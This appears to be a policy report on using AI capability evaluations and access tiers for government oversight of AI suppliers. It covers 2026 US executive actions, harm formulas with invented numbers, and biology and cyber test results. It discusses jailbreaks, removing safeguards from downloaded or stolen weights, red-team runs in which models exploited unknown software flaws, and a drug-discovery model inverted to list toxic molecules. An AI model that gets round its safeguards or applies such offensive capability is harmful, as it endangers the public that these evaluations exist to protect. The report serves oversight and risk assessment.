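# Evaluating AI capabilities and access controls as a basis for government oversight of AI suppliers

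## Why would a government ask what an AI system can do and who can use it?

Governments buy AI systems from private companies and also try to limit the harm AI can do. One way to handle both is to base oversight of each system on what harm it makes possible and who can use it. Testers establish what a system can do by giving it tasks, and officials learn who can use it by examining identity checks, contracts, account records and security. Officials can then write strict rules where a dangerous ability is easy to access, and looser ones elsewhere. Most of the practical experience comes from the United States, nearly all of it from 2026.

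The AI systems covered here run on a model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text, images or other data how to produce answers, computer code or actions. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers it has learned, can run and alter it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with more than 100 expert contributors. There is no agreed threshold for what counts as a frontier model. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, without a fixed threshold for a model's size or training, and lets the boundary shift with the tools and permissions people give a model. This definition is realistic but makes rules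 awkward to draft, because a model could cross the boundary without any change to its weights.

Suppliers safeguard their models with trained refusals, filters that block harmful requests or answers, and monitoring of users' activity. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Attackers were still getting past safeguards at a high rate when Bengio and colleagues reviewed the evidence in February 2026. It therefore matters what a model could do without safeguards, and capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, often measure this. The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security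 Testing*.

### How a model reaches its users

An AI supplier is a company that develops a model, hosts it or builds it into a product. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the models. Cloud hosts such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure own the computers that run them. Integrators build models into products for customers, such as a records system for a hospital or a planning platform for an army. Nearly all AI deployments depend on the big cloud companies for computing, storage and networks, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025). A host can therefore be a useful point of control even for models it did not help develop.

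In practice the roles overlap. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 model developers and used a language model to extract business relationships from public documents from November 2022 onwards. More than 13,000 documents yielded a network of about 9,700 organisations. The paper defines a company as upstream of another if it provides something the other needs for its AI work, and the receiving company as downstream. Many companies are both. A cloud provider, for example, may rent computers to a developer, train its own models and sell applications to the public. Public bodies are in the network too, as supporters, regulators and buyers. The map is densest around the large developers, where the search began, and it omits private deals, so it probably misses many of the longer chains that end in a small clinic or a town hall.

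*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) gives the example of a company that sells hospitals a tool for checking lung X-rays for signs of cancer. The tool also uses a voice recognition model from another firm to add doctors' spoken comments to the report. If the voice model makes mistakes, the hospital may have no contract with the people who can correct them.

People can get access to a frontier model in three main ways. The developer can run it as a service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Another firm can build it into a product that sends each request to the developer's or a host's computers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. Or the developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues use a finer scale of seven levels, from models that no outsider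 can use to models whose weights, data and code anyone may obtain and use for any purpose.

How a supplier releases a model determines how much control it keeps afterwards. According to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a company that hosts a model can monitor its use, limit the number of requests, cut off a user, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the company can do none of this to that copy. The new holder can remove the safeguards, retrain the model and pass it on without telling the developer. Websites that offer the download can remove it, which deters casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the release of weights as irreversible.

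A government may obtain an AI model through several routes at once. The US Department of Defense had Anthropic's model Claude both under a direct agreement and through Maven Smart System, a platform from the contractor Palantir, as the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026) describes in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. The route affects who can object to what. When the government gets the model through an integrator, the integrator's private agreement with the developer may govern how the military uses it, and the developer's own contract with the government may have little effect on that use.

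### The state as customer and as regulator

A government that buys AI wants a product that works, keeps working and does what its staff ask, but as a regulator it also acts for everyone a model could hurt, including people who have never heard of the supplier. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, describes the US government as the largest buyer, the rule writer and the gatekeeper to federal business, roles that no ordinary customer combines. Yet the government also depends on its suppliers. Vinh Nguyen, who was the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), calls the United States one of the largest customers of a technology that it did not design and cannot replicate.

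Suppose a developer has a model that is unusually good at finding security holes in software. A military cyber unit reasonably wants it to answer every request, because a refusal during an operation is a defect. A regulator in the same government also has good reason to want the public version to refuse many of those requests, because a stranger who asks for a working attack on a hospital network may intend to use it.

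On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed officials to set a classified threshold of cyber ability and to design a voluntary scheme for models above it. Under the scheme, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Three days later, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". He also told them to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company could disable a system on which their missions depend or prevent its use.

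The two documents do not contradict each other, because a state can want a tool for its own cyber units and not for the general public. The difficulties are practical. If a version with few limits exists, someone can leak or steal it. Officials who cannot easily replace a supplier have a reason to regulate it leniently, and officials in a contract dispute may be tempted to use their regulatory powers. The state's demands as a buyer can also spread well beyond its own offices. The Department of Defense is the biggest technology buyer in the federal government, and its contract terms can become de facto rules outside military systems, as Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported. Tillipman explains that a contractor that must meet a federal requirement writes it into its agreements with cloud platforms, resellers and developers, so a developer can be bound by the terms of a government contract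 it never signed.

### The same ability in different hands

If a supplier gives a model that finds security holes to ten hospitals whose security staff it has vetted, the hospitals will probably find and repair holes in their own networks. The supplier knows who each user is, keeps a record of requests and can close an account that starts probing someone else's systems. If the supplier instead gives the model to anyone with an internet connection, the model's abilities stay the same, but its users will include people who extort money from hospitals. Executive Order 14409 includes a version of the more careful approach. In it, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including, where appropriate, the models whose abilities put them over the classified threshold.

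Toh and Jain argue that how capable a system may become and who may obtain a given capability are separate decisions, yet the long debate over "open" and "closed" AI treats them as one. An official who has only a test result cannot tell whether a system is available to the ten hospitals or to the whole internet, and might deny the hospitals a tool they need. An official who knows only that a system is open to everyone might restrict a homework tutor because they cannot tell it from a program that writes cyberattacks.

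Toh and Jain propose matching access to capability in three tiers. Anyone could use deliberately limited models for learning, even anonymously. Researchers and businesses would get stronger models, with registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. Only vetted organisations would get frontier models, and suppliers would log their use. A system would go into the highest tier that any of its features requires, so a developer could not get a powerful model into the open tier by describing it as educational. This is only a proposal, and much depends on who assigns the tiers. Toh and Jain would give that job to independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes, because developers' self-assessments lack outside verification and legislators are slow.

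Ability and access are also less independent than the hospital example suggests. A hospital employee who types questions into a hosted service gets the model with its safeguards in place. A person who has the weights can remove the safeguards, retrain the model and connect it to other tools. An official may then learn little about what that person is running from the developer's pre-release test. Toh and Jain make this argument about open-weight models, but it applies equally to stolen ones. Vetting ten hospitals achieves little if a thief can copy the weights from the supplier's servers. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they cited research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers. An official therefore needs to know what a model can do in the form available to each group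 of people, which is harder to find out than a single test score.

### Training compute, use and company size

The amount of computation used to train a model is easier to establish than what the model can do or who can use it. Developers know roughly how much they will need before training starts, and lawmakers can write a threshold into law. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A 2023 US executive order set reporting thresholds at 10^26, but Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Toh and Jain consider computation a coarse measure and would use it only as a floor, because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount.

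Regulators can instead look at how people use a system. Britain's approach, as Brown described it in 2023, relied largely on existing regulators for each sector, so the medicines regulator would assess an X-ray tool. This suits a product with one use, but a frontier model has many, and criminals do not tell regulators how they use it.

Company size is a poor guide to danger because a small firm can modify a capable model that a large one has published. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) counts even individual developers among those who fine-tune or otherwise modify such models. Size is, however, easy to read from a firm's accounts, and a rule based on it spares small firms the paperwork.

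All three can still help officials decide where to look first. Governments can also act without an agreed trigger. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the American export controls of June 2026 as a case of this.

### Outline of events, 2024 to 2026

- 29 August 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI agree to voluntary government testing of major models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing*. The tester is the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI.
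- 20 January 2025: Trump rescinds the 2023 executive order on AI, as noted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- July 2025: The Department of Defense awards Anthropic a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Tillipman.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an executive order against burdensome state AI laws, and the law firm DWT (2025) predicts that states will challenge it.
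- January 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells the department to put "any lawful use" terms, which rule out a supplier's own limits on lawful uses, into its AI contracts within 180 days, Tillipman reports.
- 27 February 2026: The department designates Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that can exclude a supplier from government systems; Anthropic sues, and by June a court has temporarily blocked the designation, according to Tillipman.
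- April 2026: Anthropic announces its model Mythos but withholds it from the public over its cyber abilities, as the newsletter binarybreakaway (2026) recounts in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*.
- 5 May 2026: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign testing agreements with CAISI, which has completed more than 40 evaluations by then, NIST announces.
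- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 5 June 2026: Trump issues NSPM-11.
- 12 June 2026: The government uses export controls to take an Anthropic model offline and later negotiates its return, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026).
- 26 June 2026: OpenAI confirms that its GPT-5.6 models will go first to a limited number of organisations that the government has vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).
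- 2 August 2026: The European Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act are due to begin, on the timetable in BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the report of the same name.
- Early August 2026: The administration reportedly completes its voluntary framework for frontier models but declines to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.
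- December 2026: Members of Congress have put forward several proposals for government evaluation of frontier models, and none is law.

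## How can one work out which harms a system enables, and for whom?

Before officials can decide who should have a model, they need to know how it could cause harm, who could use it to cause that harm, and how much it adds to what those people can already do. Researchers have mostly studied these questions separately, but their work can be combined into a grid of harms and users, with a formula for estimating each entry. The formula works tolerably well for criminals who attack strangers, but much less well for accidents or for harm done by the government itself.

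### How AI systems cause harm

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, has collected more than 1,200 cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used these cases to identify six ways harm comes about.

Harm can be intentional. Some developers build systems to do harm, such as military targeting systems and apps that make fake nude pictures of real people. Hoffmann calls this harm by design. Other systems are misused by people who use them to cause harm against the developer's wishes. Attackers can also interfere with the system itself, for example by jailbreaking it.

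Harm can also be unintentional. An AI failure is an error, a malfunction or a biased result. A failure of human oversight happens when the people who should catch such errors don't. Integration harm comes from a system that works as intended but is used in the wrong setting. For example, Starbucks scheduled its staff with an algorithm that followed predicted customer numbers, which left employees with unpredictable hours and pay.

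When Hoffmann sorted a random sample of 200 incidents, AI failures were by far the largest group, at 89. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell misuse from harm by design, because outsiders rarely know which model somebody used. Many incidents involved simple, single-purpose systems, and Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with capability. This weakens the case for basing oversight on capability. But the database depends on press reports of past events, so it can't show what a new model will let an attacker do for the first time. Capability is still a reasonable starting point for severe misuse, though a poor one for everyday errors.

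An earlier CSET framework helps to draw up the list of harms. Each entry needs an AI system, a person or thing harmed, the harm itself, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and that harm. For example, a hiring tool that discriminates between applicants by name has caused harm, but a phone's AI assistant has not caused the bill if a child happens to dial an expensive number.

### Which users could cause it

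The same model helps some people much more than others. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) distinguishes four types of actor who might use an open-weight model. Ordinary users run it unmodified and use published jailbreaks. Skilled developers can retrain parts of it on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain all of it and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have experts, data and computers comparable to the original developer's. Ordinary users can also download a copy from which a professional team has removed the safeguards, so what they can do with the model depends partly on how more skilled people have modified it.

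Toh and Jain point out that developers' own safety frameworks and the thresholds in law set out what a developer must do as capability rises, but say little about who downstream may have the capability. They would assign a system to an access tier based on its capability, how independently it acts, the stakes where people use it, and its purpose and safety record. Independence has five levels, from a system that only answers prompts to one that can acquire resources or start other agents. The top two levels push a system towards the strictest tier even if its test scores are moderate.

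Toh and Jain also propose a ceiling on capability, above which nobody should build or deploy a system, however carefully they vet its users. Below the ceiling, they draw a curve in which permitted access falls as capability rises, but they have not measured it, so officials cannot use it to set a specific cut-off.

Hoffmann's mechanisms and a simplified set of user groups can form a grid. For a model that is good at finding security holes, part of it might look like this:

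| | Low-skilled users | Skilled criminal groups | Vetted defenders | Government agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Ransomware against small firms | Intrusion into a hospital network | A rogue employee sells details of a hole | Unlawful surveillance |
| AI failure | A faulty script wipes the user's own files | An attack spreads beyond its target | An automatic repair takes a hospital offline | A false alarm shuts down a public service |
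| Failure of oversight | A user runs code without reading it | A gang loses control of its own attack tool | Staff approve repairs without checking them | Officials blame the wrong country for an attack |

Vetting mostly affects the top row. It keeps out criminals, but a well-meaning hospital that passes every identity check can still break its own systems.

### What the model adds

Criminals broke into hospital networks before they had AI, so an official should not blame a model for all the harm its users do. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools, including other models, already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it in the case of open-weight models:

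1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They then worked through two cases. They found a considerable marginal risk from fake intimate images, because people could adapt open models to depict a particular person and run them on a phone or laptop, and defences were weak. They judged the risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low, because attackers had long had automatic tools and defenders could use the models as well.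 Kapoor and colleagues also knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model.

That second judgement dates from February 2024, and an official should not rely on it now. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a system of AI agents that found 203 confirmed, previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. The six steps are still useful, but somebody has to repeat the fourth and fifth for each generation of models.

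A harder problem is deciding what to compare a new model with. If evaluators always use the latest rival, each release can look harmless because it is only slightly better than the one before. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk across successive releases can compound into a large one. It therefore makes sense to keep two baselines, one that moves with the best model already available and one fixed at a past date. The moving baseline helps evaluators judge a single release, and the fixed one shows how much risk a series of releases has added.

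### A formula for added harm

Several research groups have expressed this reasoning as formulas. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate the harm from nine kinds of cyberattack, with and without AI. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Anterola and colleagues use a similar product, subtract the harm that would happen without AI, and multiply the result by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through an API, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights.

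*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) treats safeguards as a source of delay. A model shortens the work of an attack, but a novice who has to spend weeks getting past its safeguards may give up. The paper compares the risk without the model to the risk with the model and its safeguards.

A simple version that keeps the groups of users separate is:

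Added harm = the sum, over all groups, of number of actors × share with access × share who try × rise in chance of success × damage per success

This assumes that the model only raises the chance of success. If it also attracts new attackers or makes each attack more destructive, one has to compare the whole product with and without the model, as Murray and colleagues do.

Suppose a developer has a model that finds security holes, and two groups might misuse it. All the numbers in this example are invented.

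| | Low-skilled actors | Skilled groups |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 10,000 | 50 |
| Share who try | 10% | 100% |
| Rise in chance of success | 1 percentage point | 5 percentage points |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $20 million |
| Added harm if everyone has access | $10 million | $50 million |
| Share with access under vetting | 1% | 20% |
| Added harm under vetting | $0.1 million | $10 million |

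With open access, the model adds $60 million of harm. Defenders also use it, and save $40 million by repairing security holes before anyone attacks them, so the net harm is $20 million. Vetting reduces the added harm to $10.1 million. It also shuts out some defenders, which reduces total savings to $30 million, leaving a net benefit of $19.9 million. Vetted access is therefore $39.9 million better than open access.

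If a rival has already published an open-weight model that gives both attackers and defenders four-fifths of the effect, the new model adds only the remaining fifth. Open access then does $4 million of net harm and vetted access yields about $4 million of net benefit, so the gap between them falls to about $8 million. If the vetting scheme costs more than that to run, it is no longer worth having. But five successive open releases that each add $4 million of net harm add $20 million in total, which is why the fixed baseline matters.

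Varying the guesses also helps. If the model raises the skilled groups' chance of success by less than 3 points, open access does more good than harm. Vetted access is still better than open access at 3 points and even at 1 point, so the choice between them depends less on this guess than whether open access does more good than harm. But the benefit of the vetted release disappears if about 60% of the skilled groups get in. How often real access programmes let such people through is therefore one of the most useful things an official could find out.

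### Good uses lost

The $10 million that defenders lose under vetting is an example of what *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls the misuse-use tradeoff: almost any restriction that hinders bad uses also hinders good ones. The paper proposes multiplying two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The targetedness ratio is the share of that harm the restriction removes divided by the share of legitimate value it removes. (The paper inverts the targetedness ratio in one place, but its formula uses this version.) The product is the harm prevented for each dollar of legitimate value lost, so a restriction is worthwhile if the product is above 1, before counting the cost of running it.

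In the invented example with no rival model, the value ratio is 60 to 40, or 1.5. Vetting removes 83% of the harm and 25% of the benefit, which gives a targetedness ratio of about 3.3. The product of the two ratios is about 5, so vetting prevents about $5 of harm for each $1 of good use lost. The same calculation can show that a crude filter is not worth using. Anderljung and Hazell cite an OpenAI tool that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If a filter for harmful requests had these error rates, and a flag affected good and bad uses equally, it would be worth using only where the harm from misuse was at least about a third of the value of legitimate use.

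Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to deal with misuse later, by limiting the damage or punishing the offender, because people know more about the circumstances by then. A supplier often can't tell whether someone asking how to break into a network is a criminal or a security tester. Anderljung and Hazell think limits on capabilities are warranted when later measures aren't effective enough, when the potential harm is large, and when the limits can be well targeted.

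Toxic chemicals meet these conditions fairly well. In 2021, two researchers reversed a setting in a drug-discovery system so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within hours, on a 2015 laptop, it listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Defending the public against an unfamiliar poison is difficult, and a hosted system could block the most toxic results while approved researchers kept access. But the researchers had built their system from public data and software, so Anderljung and Hazell suspect that controls on chemicals and on the companies that synthesise them matter more than controls on the model. Limiting capability is less suited to preventing phishing emails, since a model that can't write them will also struggle with ordinary marketing.

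### When limits on capability weaken

Limits on a model work best when few organisations can build one like it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that such limits become less effective over time as more organisations gain that ability. The computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computation than GPT-3. If a government kept restricting the same level of capability, it would eventually have to supervise very small firms and perhaps individuals, which Bernardi and colleagues consider neither practical nor desirable. A government could instead restrict only the most advanced models at any given time, but older capabilities would still spread.

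They therefore want society to adapt, that is, to reduce the harm from a capability without changing who has it. Each kind of adaptation lowers a different number in the formula. Avoidance lowers the share of people who try by making harmful use harder or riskier, for instance through better detection and prosecution. Defence lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, as when a company trains its staff to spot phishing. Remedies, such as backup power for hospitals, lower the damage from each successful attack.

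In the invented example, suppose hospitals improve their defences enough to halve the advantage that the model gives skilled groups. Added harm under open access falls from $60 million to $35 million. Defenders still save $40 million, so open access now brings a net benefit of $5 million, even though the model and its users haven't changed. Tse and colleagues similarly conclude that whether a release crosses a risk threshold depends partly on how well the society that receives it can absorb the harm.

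Adaptation is slow, though. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the danger. A temporary limit on access can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time, so a government that imposes one should presumably plan how defenders will use it.

### Rare catastrophes and guessed numbers

An average can hide the outcome that matters most. If the example also included a single group for which the model raises the yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of damage by one in 10,000, that group would add $100 million of expected harm. This is more than everything else in the example combined, although in almost every year the damage would not occur. If the true figure is one in a million, the group adds only $1 million. Nobody can tell these two probabilities apart by observation, yet the result depends on which one is used. For biological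 weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical threshold. A ceiling like Toh and Jain's is cruder than an expected value, but it does not depend on knowing such a small probability.

Even for ordinary cybercrime, most of the numbers are guesses. The nine experts who gave Murray and colleagues estimates for one ransomware scenario disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which explains the approach in full, handles this uncertainty by turning each estimate into a range and combining the ranges through repeated random sampling. The resulting spread of possible harms shows more of the uncertainty than a single figure would, but it still depends on what the experts know. Murray and colleagues advise against using their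 exact numbers for decisions.

Anterola and colleagues are similarly careful about their calculation that a supplier would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would allow to keep added cyber harm below $1 billion a year. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, the target would vary from about 7.5% to 0.75%. They also assumed the figures for how much each type of access reduces harm. Their finding that public access would add more than $1 billion a year in harm holds across the whole range, but whether a particular vetting scheme would be good enough depends on which estimate one uses.

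### Harm without a misuser

The formula counts people who try to do harm, so it gives zero when nobody does. For ordinary accidents, one can instead multiply the number of deployments by the failure rate and the damage per failure. Giving more well-meaning users access then raises the total, and checking their intentions does not lower it. Multiplication still misses some of the danger, because many products depend on the same few models. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in one open-weight model can cause failures in many products at once.

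Loss of control is harder to fit into the formula. Bernardi and colleagues describe institutions that hand over more and more decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better, until people can no longer supervise the results. Each step might look reasonable. There is no attacker to exclude and no record of past cases from which to estimate a rate. Officials can still limit how independently a system acts, or require human approval for high-stakes decisions, but they would have to justify such rules by judgement rather than with the formula.

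### The government as a user

Government agencies are likely to be among the first to get access under any vetting scheme, and in the worked example they would count as defenders whose savings offset the harm. But some of the clearest cases of damage from AI involve government decisions. Hoffmann describes how a testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating in English tests that immigrants to Britain had to pass. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the British government cancelled thousands of visas and began deportations. CSET recounts that the Dutch tax authority's software wrongly identified thousands of families as benefit cheats and treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk. Many of the families fell into debt.

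Neither system was a frontier model, and no test of dangerous capabilities would have stopped either. The government column of the grid therefore needs its own evidence, such as error rates, the number of people affected and whether they can appeal.

Governments also have an interest in what counts as harm. Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge that "misuse" is a contentious, political concept. Their examples include China's use of AI in the persecution of the Uyghurs, which the Chinese authorities would presumably classify as public safety. With weapons, the harm is deliberate and may be lawful. Hoffmann suggests limiting it to what is necessary, under clear rules that people can contest, with independent bodies that can investigate and audit. An agency that wants a system is badly placed to assess the harms of its own use, so somebody outside the agency should do it, with access to the agency's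 records.

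## How are dangerous capabilities measured, and what have the tests found?

Testers can come closer to measuring the rise in an attacker's chance of success than any other number in an estimate of added harm. They give the model the hard parts of a harmful task, or similar tasks, and see how far it gets. Most published results concern cyberattacks and biological weapons. They come from CAISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models.

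### Kinds of test

Question sets are the simplest kind of test. A tester writes questions that usually only people with specialist experience can answer, gives them to experts and the model, and compares the scores. The tester can easily repeat this for each new model. But a model that can explain why a laboratory experiment failed might be unable to guide a beginner through one.

Cyber tests can come closer to the real task, because the real task also happens on a computer. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI has 96 of these narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, which it describes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The easiest tasks suit someone with little security knowledge, such as a data analyst, and the hardest suit a specialist with more than ten years' experience.

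A real attack requires dozens of such steps in sequence, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to take over, starting from inside. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model or its safeguards without a fixed list of questions. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's security researchers told the model to attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory, and supervised it without giving it ideas. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and used them to break in. This took 29 hours for a version of the browser without some of the usual protections, another 12 hours for the official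 release, and less than 12 hours for the operating system. The result is strong evidence that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws, but it is hard to compare with results for other models, because their testers may choose easier or harder targets.

Of these tests, only an uplift trial directly measures the difference a model makes to people. Testers randomly divide participants into a group with the model and a group with only ordinary resources, such as a search engine, and compare how many succeed at a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. Trials need many participants. Suppose 5 of 50 people succeed without the model and 10 of 50 succeed with it. The success rate has doubled, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points, so the model may have made no difference. In biology, a realistic trial also needs a laboratory and trained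 supervisors, and developers may have released a better model by the time the trial ends.

### With and without safeguards

A model that fails a test may be unable to do the task, or it may have refused. To find out what the model can do, testers turn off its safeguards or use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse. The result is a better guide to what someone who stole the weights could do. To estimate what a customer of the hosted service could do, testers leave the safeguards on.

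The two results can differ widely. OpenAI tested how often GPT-6 Astra would write a working demonstration that a security hole could be exploited. It completed 2.4% of these tasks with standard safeguards and 92% in the configuration for vetted defenders. For simulated attacks of the kind that companies commission against themselves, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even for vetted defenders, the model fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test that covered a wider range of cyber tasks.

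Anthropic offers one model under two names. Vetted organisations get Mythos 5, while the public gets Fable 5, which has filters that detect cyber requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 at developing attacks, while Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8. An official who tested only Fable 5 would badly underestimate the underlying model's ability to develop attacks.

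Biology safeguards let more high-risk prompts through. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, on the same test two months later, refused 82.9% of high-risk prompts and answered 95.3% of safe ones. Astra therefore let through about half as many high-risk prompts as Sol, but refused more of the safe ones. SecureBio cautions that answers to high-risk prompts vary in how dangerous they are.

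### From threat to verdict

OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-6 Astra illustrate how a developer moves from concern about a harm to a decision. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "High" threshold, which a model reaches if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI prioritizes biological threats over chemical ones because they could do more harm.

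The next step is to work out what stops novices now. OpenAI believes one of the main obstacles is laboratory skill, especially the tacit knowledge that scientists pick up through practice and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. It tests models on these skills with four question sets. For one set, scientists wrote down procedures they had used, introduced realistic mistakes and described the failed result. The model has to find and correct the mistake.

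OpenAI then tries to get the model's best performance, for instance by varying the prompts and tools. Because the model refuses some questions, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct. For three of the sets, the threshold is the score that would put someone in the top fifth of human experts. For the set on tacit knowledge, it is the score from answering each question with the experts' most common answer.

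| Question set | Questions | Bar | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

GPT-6 Astra passed three of the four bars, so as a precaution OpenAI treats it as High. Without the adjustment for refusals, it would have passed only two. The adjustment is generous, but the model would still pass the tacit knowledge bar with refusals excluded. The scores imply that it refused 16 of the 60 questions and answered 38 of the other 44 correctly, or 86%.

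The scores that models must beat are less reliable. Only 12 experts took the test on unpublished procedures, so the cut-off for the top fifth depends on two or three people. OpenAI thinks that this test and the one on tacit knowledge may have become too easy to be useful, and may retire them. The largest assumption, though, is that answers to test questions show how serious the threat is. OpenAI wants to know whether a novice could do the work, but no novice takes part in the four tests. Its system card mentions earlier uplift studies in laboratories without giving their results, and OpenAI acknowledges that further studies could change its conclusion.

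A second threshold, "Critical", covers a model that can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole process without human intervention. GPT-6 Astra fell short of the bar on all four tests for this threshold. It came closest on a test of predicting how well variants of a virus shell would package, where its predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the laboratory results and the bar was 0.60. OpenAI set these bars partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it says choosing a bar was difficult for three of the tests.

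It is also unclear whether GPT-6 Astra knows much more biology than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It got the highest score SecureBio has recorded on virology troubleshooting, but it did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens and worse on another. OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some of its own adjusted scores mostly to more frequent refusals.

### Cyber results

Progress in cyberattacks has been much clearer. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks. A year later, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the first of the Mythos models, succeeded at them 73% of the time. It was also the first model to take over the whole of The Last Ones. AISI's published results on its ranges since then include the following:

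| Model | Simulated network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
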